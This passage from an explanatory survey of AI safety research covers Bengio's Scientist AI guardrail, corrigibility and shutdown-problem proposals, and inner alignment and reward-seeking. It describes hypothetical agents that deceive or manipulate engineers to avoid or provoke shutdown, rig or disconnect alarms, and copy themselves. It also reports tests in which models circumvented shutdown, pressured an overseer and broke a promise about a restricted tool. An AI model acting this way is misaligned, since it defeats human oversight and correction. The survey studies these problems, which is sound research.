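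Nobody has built the system that would label the sources. Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve but give no finished algorithm. Even a sensor log is hard to label correctly. Suppose someone has recalibrated a sensor to read low, and it reports 231 volts. If the labeller records "The voltage was 231" as a fact instead of "The sensor reported 231 volts", the predictor will treat a false statement as true.

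### Imitating people on request

The predictor could still imitate people. It gives a probability to any statement, including statements about which word an author will write next, so a user could build a text one word at a time. Bengio and colleagues present this as a sign that the design keeps all of a language model's abilities. This ability to imitate also means that the data format alone doesn't keep human drives out of the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

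In 2023 Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers studied conditioning predictive models, a strategy that relies on such questions. The user describes a situation and asks a language model what text would appear in it, such as a paper from 2040 that solves the alignment problem. The danger is that the most likely author of such a good paper may be an AI with goals of its own. Suppose AI systems write 1 per cent of papers in 2040, and 1 in 100 of their papers is this good, compared with one in a million of the papers people write. The chance that an AI wrote the paper is then 99 per cent, and a good predictor will write what that AI would have written. Hubinger's group suggested adding conditions to the description that make such an AI less likely, for example that nobody has built one.

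Scientist AI's users could instead ask whether the paper's claims are true. They would then not have to treat the imagined author's words as the answer, but this helps only after someone has found a paper worth asking about.

### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward or select a predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and keeping whichever saved version of the network worked best in use. MONA still rewards an action's immediate result, whereas consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the predictor for any effect it has.

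The predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. If the company later records what happened, it can add that record to the dataset for a new predictor as further evidence to explain.

A formal version uses symmetry. Let σ be a way of swapping future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Applying σ to a predictor Q gives a predictor σQ that treats each event as Q treated its counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap:

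chance of a step from Q to Q′ = chance of a step from σQ to σQ′

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the forecast. Swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It can still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and they have not analysed this.

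### Predictions that affect their own truth

Suppose a predictor announces the chance that a city will run out of fuel tomorrow. If it announces 10 per cent, people stay calm and the chance is 10 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, everyone rushes to fill up and the chance is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate. A common score for forecasts is squared error, which averages p × (1 − p) for an accurate forecast p. That is 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. A predictor trained to minimise the error of its published forecasts would therefore learn to publish the alarming forecast, which causes the shortage.

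The problem is familiar from research on oracle AI, meaning systems that only answer questions. Much of the early work tried to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals. A contributor to the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argued that calling a system an oracle or a tool does not make it safe, because its safety depends on the mathematics inside it.

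One older solution is to erase a small random share of the oracle's answers before anyone reads them, and to score the oracle only on those. The oracle then gains nothing by influencing its readers. But if one answer in 1,000 is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 999. Its answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, so its forecast of a city's fuel supply would leave out the effect of the forecast itself.

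Scientist AI adapts this idea. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible forecast, q. A forecast is consistent if:

q = Q(shortage | the system publishes q)

Separate code, called the scaffold, searches for consistent forecasts and finds two, 10 and 99 per cent. It chooses between them by a written rule, such as taking the one with the lower predicted harm. If no forecast is consistent, it takes one that is close to consistent. The choice still affects the city, but people can audit the rule behind it.

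The scaffold needs accurate answers about unpublished forecasts, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Only one forecast reaches the city each day, so the data never show what effect the others would have had.

### The guardrail

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the predictor to decide whether to release an answer or allow an action. People first define a harmful event, such as a blackout. The guardrail then calculates:

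added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the added risk, measured as the increase in log-odds, reaches a threshold, α, the guardrail withholds the answer. A command that raises the chance of a blackout from one in a million to two in a million has an added risk of 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it if α is 0.5.

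Small risks can build up. A command with an added risk of 0.1 passes the rule for single answers, but 100 such commands, if each adds its full effect, multiply the odds of a blackout by about 22,000, from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A, on the added risk of the whole deployment. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays within this limit, so they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

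The formula also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which, as with CCO's fallback, may not be true for a grid.

### Theorem 5.26

The predictor itself might be dangerous and give low estimates of harm so that the guardrail lets a disaster through. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance that training produces such a predictor. Here, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the risk by more than A compared with withholding every answer.

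The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

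To turn this into a theorem, they sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each is from the Bayesian posterior. Two quantities then matter:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

At every step of training:

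chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because training leaves the predictor in some band, and the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is also at most C × R. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

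Everything therefore depends on the sizes of C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats interchangeable futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C exists |
| R is tiny | Argued informally, with a proof for an idealised case |
| C is small | Argued informally |
| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
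| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or checked for each use |
| The data labels are correct | Required, with no finished method |

The idealised case for R assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction. If the predictor answers a million questions and 10,000 of them are critical to safety, about 1 per cent of its total squared error should fall on the critical ones. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 2 per cent falls on them is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

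Neural networks don't err at random, though. A network that has learned the false rule "friendly replies are harmless" could make all 10,000 of the chatbot guardrail's errors for that reason alone. If one network in 1,000 at some level of loss has learned this rule, R is at least 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary easily. They propose testing this by searching for dangerous predictors at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the search can't confirm that claim even if it finds none.

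### Goals that training doesn't reward

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. Training starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and moves towards the posterior, which has none either. Because the training is consequence-invariant, it does not push the network to acquire goals along the way.

But training can produce a trait without rewarding it directly. If reasoning towards goals helps a network make predictions, training could favour it just by rewarding accuracy, and some of those goals might concern the outside world. Bengio and colleagues include this possibility in C, so the theorem accounts for it but doesn't rule it out. They suggest comparing networks with similar loss to see whether anything the training procedure responds to, such as the size of its corrections, also predicts danger.

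Bengio and colleagues also require the predictor to keep no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to organise. A network could still deceive consistently by applying the same fixed rule to every question. People can inspect the statements that support its answers, which might expose such a rule. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in words, so their approach only partly solves the problem of eliciting its knowledge.

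A simpler result avoids C. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, so it would be safe if the posterior were safe behind the guardrail. This result doesn't cover networks that stop training early, as all real networks do. The posterior can also be wrong, and both results measure danger by its estimates. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it.

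### Putting the predictor inside an agent

In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described how to turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the system asks how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It could then choose:

action = the a that maximises Q(goal met and no harm | the agent does a)

This system is again a planner, with the predictor as its world model. Unlike the reward model in Christiano's 2018 design, an honest predictor could estimate both whether the grid is in good condition and whether it will look good on the screens.

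Honest predictions don't correct a bad goal, however. If the goal is fewer outages, the predictor will correctly predict that loosening the safety thresholds achieves it. The definition of harm has to exclude that plan and every other bad plan the search might find. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor doesn't pursue it as a goal. That argument is weaker once an agent searches for actions that pass the guardrail.

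Search also undermines the argument from coordination. Suppose an honest predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000, at random. If an agent submits 10,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent, even though the errors are uncoordinated. Theorem 5.26 does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, or harm that takes only one mistake, such as a single command that blacks out the grid.

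Operators could limit how many plans an agent may submit, as they can with best-of-n sampling, and investigate an agent whose plans the guardrail keeps rejecting. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor first forecasts the consequences.

Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could give an agent the same guarantees if developers trained the predictor in a modified way. The paper published three months later leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, and warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

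### Progress towards a working system

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. It plans to show its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite an early program from 2022 that learned to approximate a posterior over causal structures. The program is evidence that one part of the approach can work, but it didn't handle statements in ordinary language.

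Retraining an existing language model would be the quickest way to build a prototype. Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could show whether the method improves honesty and accuracy. But their safety argument wouldn't apply to the retrained model, because the argument holds only for a network that starts from random settings, and a language model may already have absorbed human drives.

Training a leading model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, and LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time. Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing the main components at scale.

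Bengio argues that developers could reuse most of their data and techniques, and that a model trained to find the truth might be more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would then have a commercial reason to adopt the method. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, but the disagreement remains unsettled because the paper doesn't measure how well such a predictor performs.

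## Planners that ask, defer and accept shutdown

Any of the designs described so far could contain a mistake. Engineers who find one will want to switch the planner off or change its goal, and a planner with a fixed goal has a reason to stop them. Suppose the grid agent predicts 14.6 outages over the next year if it keeps running and 36 if the engineers switch it off. If it estimates a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, disabling the switch reduces the expected number of outages by 2.14. A score that counts outages is enough to create this incentive, even if the agent has no survival instinct.

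Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same point about changes of goal in *Corrigibility*. An agent judges a proposed new goal by its present one. Suppose its present goal is to minimise outages, and the engineers want it to protect hospitals even if that means more outages elsewhere. The agent predicts more outages and scores the change badly. Learning that the engineers meant to give it the new goal all along doesn't alter that score. Avoiding shutdown is also a simple way to keep options open, which many goals favour according to the power-seeking theorems.

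### The off-switch game

One response is to make the planner unsure of its goal, so that it can learn from people's corrections. In an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing it exactly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a small example in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

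Suppose the grid agent wants to install new code, which has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting an informed engineer decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the engineer allows good code and stops bad code.

If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is:

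advantage = the smaller of P(U > 0) × average gain and P(U < 0) × average loss

In this example, the advantage of deferring is 6, the smaller of 6 and 8. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This result assumes that the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If it treated being switched off as a random event, deferring would never beat the best alternative.

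The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the code is good. The last column shows the value of deferring to an engineer who makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time.

| Chance the code is good | Act at once | Perfect engineer decides | Fallible engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

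With a perfect engineer, the advantage falls from 6 to 2, then to 0.2 and finally to zero. But with the fallible engineer, an agent that is 99 per cent sure does better by bypassing the switch.

A machine should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning could lead an overconfident planner to resist shutdown by its engineers if it judged them no more competent than toddlers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The paper warns against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*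 (2017), a robot that knows too little about what people want will ask so often that it is no longer useful.

### Fully updated deference

A planner's uncertainty about its goal may protect people only for a while. The LessWrong page on fully updated deference argues that such a planner would do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its choice of colour, but it would learn nothing from their objections to the paperclips.

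Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people may know facts a planner lacks. An engineer who knows that a crew is working on line 7 should be able to stop a planner that lacks this information, even if it has learned the engineer's preferences perfectly. This is a reason to keep an off switch even for a planner that has correctly learned what people want. The opposing argument is that such a planner doesn't need one, because it will stop whenever people would want it to, but that may fail when the planner is missing facts they have.

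This reply assumes that the planner learns in the right way. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to express dissatisfaction if anything goes wrong. The agent tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists attempts to stop it drugging them. Assistance games are formally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which agents with an incorrect reward function fail to shut down, prevent people from pressing the button or press it themselves.

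Designers could start the planner with a range of possible preferences broad enough to always include the right ones. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* objects that no computer could reason about every possible world and set of values. Any practical planner will leave some out, and its designers may not know which.

### Learning preferences during deployment

Marklund and colleagues, whose theorems assume a fixed objective, suggest that planners keep learning what people want after deployment. The planner could learn in three ways:

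- Designers watch what it does and give feedback, for example by objecting when the grid agent loosens a safety threshold.
- The agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of, such as whether a short planned outage is better than a small risk of a long one.
- The agent learns from its surroundings, perhaps by noticing which customers already have backup generators.

In the paper's example with a million groups of outcomes, the minimum information needed would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits if designers could wait until they knew which group was possible.

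But the feedback has to arrive before the damage, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe. If the grid agent blacks out a region on its first day, the engineers can express disapproval only after the harm is done.

### Asking before risky steps

A planner could avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help before it takes an action that might cause one. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn what an action does by trying it, which is too late if the action is a trap, meaning a mistake that can't be undone. In 2019 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy introduced delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand any decision to an advisor.

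The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and what earns reward. It picks one at random, weighted by how likely each now seems, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If an action might be a trap under another still-plausible hypothesis, the agent lets the advisor act and watches. Suppose one hypothesis implies that opening breaker 12 will destroy a transformer. The agent assumes the advisor never falls into traps, so if the advisor opens breaker 12, the agent can discard that hypothesis.

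Kosoy proved a limit on regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. As the horizon gets longer, the average regret per step approaches zero, even though the agent has only one life and the world contains traps. The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, and one of the hypotheses is correct.
- The advisor never falls into a trap.
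- In every situation, the advisor has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action.

The last assumption matters most for a planner that is supposed to outperform people. If the advisor takes the best action one time in 20, the agent needs to watch 59 decisions in the same situation for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that action at least once. If the advisor takes it one time in a million, the agent needs to watch about three million decisions. Quantilizers have the same difficulty with plans that people would almost never think of.

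Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more cautious agent in 2020. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a level, β. It then chooses the plan with the best result in the worst of these models. Suppose the grid agent is deciding between new code and a small patch:

| World model | Probability | New code | Small patch |
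|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 0.15 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

With β = 0.7 the agent considers only model A and installs the new code. With β = 0.9 it also considers model B, where the worst result is 4 for the new code and 5 for the patch, so it chooses the patch. Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so it occasionally lets a mentor act and learns from the results.

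Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause any given kind of event. If a nationwide blackout has never happened, the agent's records fit both a model in which one would be harmless and a model in which it would end all reward forever. A pessimistic agent takes the second model seriously, so it avoids causing a blackout without anyone having to list blackouts as harmful. They also proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

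The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly. One of its world models has to be correct, and the pessimistic models need enough prior probability for the agent to consider them. The mentor can still cause a disaster. The agent's caution about unprecedented events also applies to good ones, such as curing Alzheimer's disease. A guarantee that the agent will match its mentor is reassuring for a grid, but it doesn't promise the superhuman performance that would justify building the planner.

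### The shutdown problem

Learning and asking questions help only if the planner accepts what people tell it. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to correct it or switch it off. Such a system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, it should repair it or at least report the failure. Any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

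Soares and colleagues want a design that never gives the agent a reason to resist. Adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour doesn't solve the problem. If deception is penalised, an agent that wants to keep its goal would look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

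Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. They combine two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down:

U = normal utility if nobody presses the button, and shutdown utility if someone does

Everything depends on how much shutting down is worth. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points and the engineers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. For 2 points' worth of effort, the agent can mislead them into thinking that all is well, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. For the same effort, it can alarm them, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. If c is the value of shutting down, its options are worth:

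- leave the engineers alone: 50 + 0.5c
- reassure them falsely: 0.9 × 98 + 0.1c = 88.2 + 0.1c
- alarm them: 0.1 × 98 + 0.9c = 9.8 + 0.9c

If c is below 95.5, the agent deceives the engineers to stay on. If c is above 100.5, it tries to get them to press the shutdown button, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. The safe range narrows as manipulation gets easier. If deceiving the engineers loses the agent 0.01 points, c has to be between about 99.98 and 100.003.

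In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson deliberately accept a high value of c. Their AI wants to be shut down, so if it escapes human control, it should switch itself off instead of harming anyone. They acknowledge that it would also have reason to manipulate people into pressing the button, but they consider this less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Their proposal is safer if the AI can press the button itself, but then it may shut down before doing any work.

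### Why utility indifference fails

Instead of guessing the right value of c, designers could have the agent calculate it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with an AI that people can destroy with explosives. A clever AI would simply seize the detonator, so Armstrong looks for a way to make it indifferent. The usual method is to pay compensation whenever someone presses the button:

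compensation = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone does

The agent then expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to prevent the press or to cause one for its own sake. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the aim that the AI should want to keep the switch even if it can rewrite itself.

The compensation also removes incentives the agent should have. Because the agent gets the same value whether or not someone presses the button, it ranks its actions only by how well things will go if nobody does. It will therefore spend nothing on equipment needed only during a shutdown, such as a controller that brings the grid to a safe state. It also has no reason to report a fault just to help engineers decide whether to shut it down. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt treat the shutdown problem as two decisions, one before the shutdown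 instruction and one after it. They want a system to keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and to ensure that shutting down does no harm.

The formula can even reward the agent for influencing when people press the button. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm, and normal work is worth 100 in calm weather and 0 in a storm. If the engineers' decision doesn't depend on the weather, the agent expects 50. If it rigs an alarm so that they press the button in every storm, the weather is calm whenever nobody presses it. Normal work then has an expected utility of 100 when the button isn't pressed, and the compensation raises the agent's utility to 100 when it is. The agent would therefore give up as much as 50 points to rig the alarm, even though doing so does nothing to protect the grid.

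### Having no preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) traces the difficulty of getting agents to accept shutdown to the assumption that they can rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent is indifferent between early and later shutdown only when the two outcomes are exactly equal in value, so any small improvement to the later one gives it a reason to resist early shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that small improvements don't make them prefer later shutdown.

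A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means it has many preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

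People have incomplete preferences too. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose the mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Critics argue that such an agent could end up worse off by trading mint with chocolate chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. Thornley replies that it can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

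Random choice between lives doesn't mean random resistance to shutdown. In practice, an agent can never be certain when shutdown will come, so each of its actions leaves some chance of every length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays a cost just to change the chances of different lengths. This holds even for an agent that cares only about paperclips:

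| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown, per cent | 90 | 10 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each length, so the agent always allows it.

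The proof assumes that resisting shutdown sets back the agent's other goals to some extent. Suppose instead that the agent can avoid shutdown by copying itself to a larger computer, which would also let it make more paperclips no matter how soon it was shut down. Even a neutral agent would then resist.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that Thornley's agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. For example, the agent might give up useful work now to prepare for next year, even if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of still running then.

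### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, test a way of training such agents. An agent plays the same small game 32 times in a row. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, it earns:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × coins collected / most coins possible in a game of that length

Here n is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9 and an agent with two lengths available has chosen the long game in all four rounds so far. In round five, it can earn at most 0.81 for a long game and 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random, then collect as many coins as it can.

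Agents trained from scratch on gridworlds became much more neutral. In new gridworlds, they unexpectedly collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did. Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models with 8 billion parameters on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks, then tested them on a new kind of question, in which a model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

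| Model | Average chance of paying, before | After | Questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 29.7 | 59.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 22.7 | 53.0 | 0.0 |

All figures are percentages. The training clearly carried over to the new questions, but these models still paid between a fifth and a third of the time, and a neutral agent would never pay. The models were also only answering questions about shutdown rather than facing it. In an earlier test, training reduced how often a smaller model influenced a human overseer to delay shutdown, from 91 to 47 per cent of the time.

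In the discussion of the paper, one respondent concedes that POST doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents that lack this neutrality, but adds that exact copies would be neutral too. The respondent also argues that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to create new agents secretly, so people would probably notice them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that choosing between game lengths at random lowers performance. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The usefulness score that Cullen and colleagues report omits this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. They acknowledge this, but argue that an agent that always chose the long game might resist shutdown. A neutral grid agent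 might likewise refuse to spend anything on a backup battery for its own computer. This drawback is modest if engineers look after the computer, but larger for a planner that has to maintain itself.

### Other formal proposals

*Corrigibility Transformation* modifies any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block updates without losing any reward. If it accepts an update, it receives the predicted amount, so it loses nothing by accepting. The method meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, and an extension covers the fifth, that any new agents must also obey shutdown commands. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require an agent that already tries to do what people want. It does need accurate predictions about what happens when the agent blocks an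 update, which engineers want to be rare.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment. In the proof, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. An agent that maximises total reward has a strong reason to do this and then avoid being switched off. The argument is weaker for a planner that judges the future by its present goal, because replacing its reward would mean abandoning that goal.

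Nayebi's solution is to rank the limit on side effects strictly above the task. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth rank higher still, in that order. If the ranking is completely strict, however, the agent would neglect the grid to make its off switch one-millionth more reliable.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can compensate for losing another, as in Nayebi's ranking. The paper extends the assistance game so that the person's message contains a shutdown instruction, which the robot can block or cause. One of its conditions is that the robot's preferences about tasks and its preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other.

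### Would a planner ignore a clear request?

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as these proposals assume. An agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, just as a dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but may still drop it when its owner says so. An urgent request is also evidence that something is badly wrong, which gives the agent a reason to comply, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have. Thorstad also rejects an assumption behind one power-seeking theorem, that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one, even if the training data included no albino snakes.

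Thorstad reports recent tests in which some leading models circumvented shutdown to finish a task. Clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this behaviour. The tests involved no serious harm, so they are weak evidence about what a much stronger planner would do with more at stake.

Thorstad's argument is most convincing for an agent that already gives some weight to what people want. The paperclip maker in Thornley's example gives no weight to what people want, so it would treat an engineer's urgent request only as a sign that someone was about to interfere with its paperclips. Whether people need the more demanding proposals therefore depends largely on which goals training produces.

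## Finding and changing the goal inside a learned planner

Developers choose the reward that a network trains on, but they don't directly choose the goal it ends up with. If training produces a learned planner, that planner may pursue the goal the developers had in mind or a different one that earned just as much reward during training.

Suppose the grid agent trains in a simulator where every outage sets off an alarm. A network that plans to prevent outages and a network that plans to keep the alarms quiet earn the same reward. They behave differently only on the real grid, where the second network can disconnect the alarms.

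### How a network learns the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described this problem. It called a learned planner a mesa-optimiser and divided alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the reward matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the planner's own goal matches the reward. For example, if an agent loosens safety thresholds because its reward counts outages, outer alignment has failed. If it silences alarms instead, inner alignment has failed, because the reward counts outages, not alarms.

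The most worrying case is deceptive alignment. A planner that detects that it is in training may behave well so that training doesn't change its goal. It may then pursue that goal once nobody can correct it, and engineers would see nothing wrong until then.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simpler failure in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. It could still avoid obstacles, but it used that skill for the wrong purpose. The experiment doesn't show that the agent planned anything, because a simple habit of running right would produce the same behavior.

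### Models that aim to please the grader

Language models in reinforcement learning get their rewards from a grader, usually an automated process that scores their work. A model could learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its designers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

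Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its software tests but solves the problem properly because it expects the grader to notice. That model seeks reward without hacking. An agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a game is hacking without seeking reward, because it has no concept of a grader.

A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature, f, while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. A post about the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure:

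grader gap = rate of f when only the grader prefers it − rate of f when only the developer prefers it

It would be easier to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

The main experiment used checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) from a run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

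| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task, per cent | Believes grader rewards honesty, per cent | Grader gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint normally broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. It became honest when documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended mostly on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

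Across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less, so the later checkpoints had probably not simply become more obedient to everyone.

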